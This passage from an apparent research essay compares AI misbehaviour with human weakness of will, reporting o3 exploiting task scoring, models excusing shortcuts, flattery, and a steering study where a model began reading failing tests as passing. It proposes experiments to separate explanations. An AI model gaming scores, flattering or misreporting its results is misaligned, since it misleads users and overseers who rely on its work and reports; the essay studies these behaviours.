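People also do things they consider wrong, such as lighting a cigarette while thinking they shouldn't. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or akrasia. Huang and colleagues found similar correlations for people and models, but their data come from questionnaires and hypothetical dilemmas, so they don't show that the gap between judgment and behaviour has the same cause in both.

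The smoker holds her judgment while she smokes, and she is aware of both. o3 judged its cheating only afterward, when asked, and might never have done so without the question. To show akrasia, o3 would have to condemn the plan in its reasoning and then adopt it anyway. The coding agents that cite an instruction and ignore it are closer to this, but they may cite a rule without endorsing it.

In *Intention and Weakness of Will* (1999), the philosopher Richard Holton argues that weakness of will means giving up a resolution too easily. This account fits models even less well. A smoker who resolves to quit still has her resolution the next morning, and can feel ashamed of breaking it or hide the cigarettes. A model that promises to stop flattering retains nothing of the promise in its next conversation unless someone has stored it, so it depends on the user or developer to help it follow through.

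Ozer and Nti tried to apply theories of human crime to models, without claiming that models feel temptation or stress. Criminologists have long observed that offenders often accept the rules but make excuses for breaking them, such as saying that nobody was hurt. The 65 answers that chose a shortcut in the workplace dilemmas contained 146 times as many excuses of this kind as answers that rejected it. But for 64 of those 65, the researchers had told the model to assume human impulses, so the models may have been writing the way people under temptation write.

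In the dilemmas, each increase in pressure raised the odds of choosing a shortcut by 40 per cent. Neither pressure nor a warning that a human auditor would check every change had a statistically reliable effect in the programming tasks. The results therefore do not clearly show that pressure affects conduct as theories of human crime would predict.

METR paid human testers more for better scores on its tasks, but knew of only one who had exploited the scoring in a way similar to o3. It said people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them. A theory that models are like weak-willed people would have to explain why models exploit scoring this way so much more often than people do. Training that rewarded high scores on similar tasks is a more direct explanation.

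### Tests that would separate the explanations

A researcher can put the same model in the same situation many times and change only one thing, which she can't do with a person. To study flattery, she could give the model essays that each contain a serious known flaw and count how often it praises an essay without mentioning the flaw. She would also confirm that the model can find the flaw when asked directly and that it calls flattery wrong. Under each explanation, a different change should reduce the praise.

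| Change | Explanation it would support if flattery fell |
|---|---|
| State the rule against flattery just before the essay | Judging and acting depend on separate contexts |
| Ask whether the rule applies to this essay, then request the feedback | The model accepts the rule but does not see that it applies |
| Move the same request from a long chat to a new one | The long context outweighed the rule |
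| Train the model on frank feedback instead of on statements about frankness | Earlier training had changed statements more than conduct |

She could test promises by having the model promise to be frank, then comparing its feedback later in that chat with its feedback in a new one. If the promise helps only in the first chat, a user who wants frank feedback would do better to save an instruction in the settings than to rely on an apology.

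To compare the training methods, a researcher would train one copy of a model on essays and interviews that condemn flattery, and another copy on plain, accurate feedback that never mentions it. If training on rules mainly changes a model's stated opinions, the first copy should condemn flattery more strongly but flatter nearly as much as before. The second should flatter less, even if its stated opinions hardly change. Jose and Stastny's documents about reward hacking approximate the first half of this experiment, but with cheating instead of flattery.

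A further test could measure how reliable a model's confessions of flattery are. The researcher would accuse the model of flattery after both flattering and frank replies and record how often it agrees in each case. She could also show it the same replies labelled as another model's work. If it calls a reply flattering under that label but denies this when the reply is presented as its own, it can recognise flattery but doesn't report its own honestly.

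Researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether it represents a rule without acting on it. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, show how this might be done for cheating. They used everyday stories, none about cheating, to find a direction in three models' activations that represents a task going badly. Activity along this direction rose in the turns before a model cheated on impossible or difficult programming tasks. When they subtracted a moderate amount of this direction from Qwen3.6-27B's activations, the model cheated less.

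When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted more of the direction, the model began to interpret failing tests as passing. An intervention can therefore reduce cheating either by weakening the push to cheat or by stopping the model from noticing that it has failed. In GPT-OSS-20B, the direction separated cheating runs from honest successes but not from honest failures, so in that model it may track failure more than any tendency to cheat. A similar experiment on flattery would need to check, after each change, that the model can still find the flaw in the essay.
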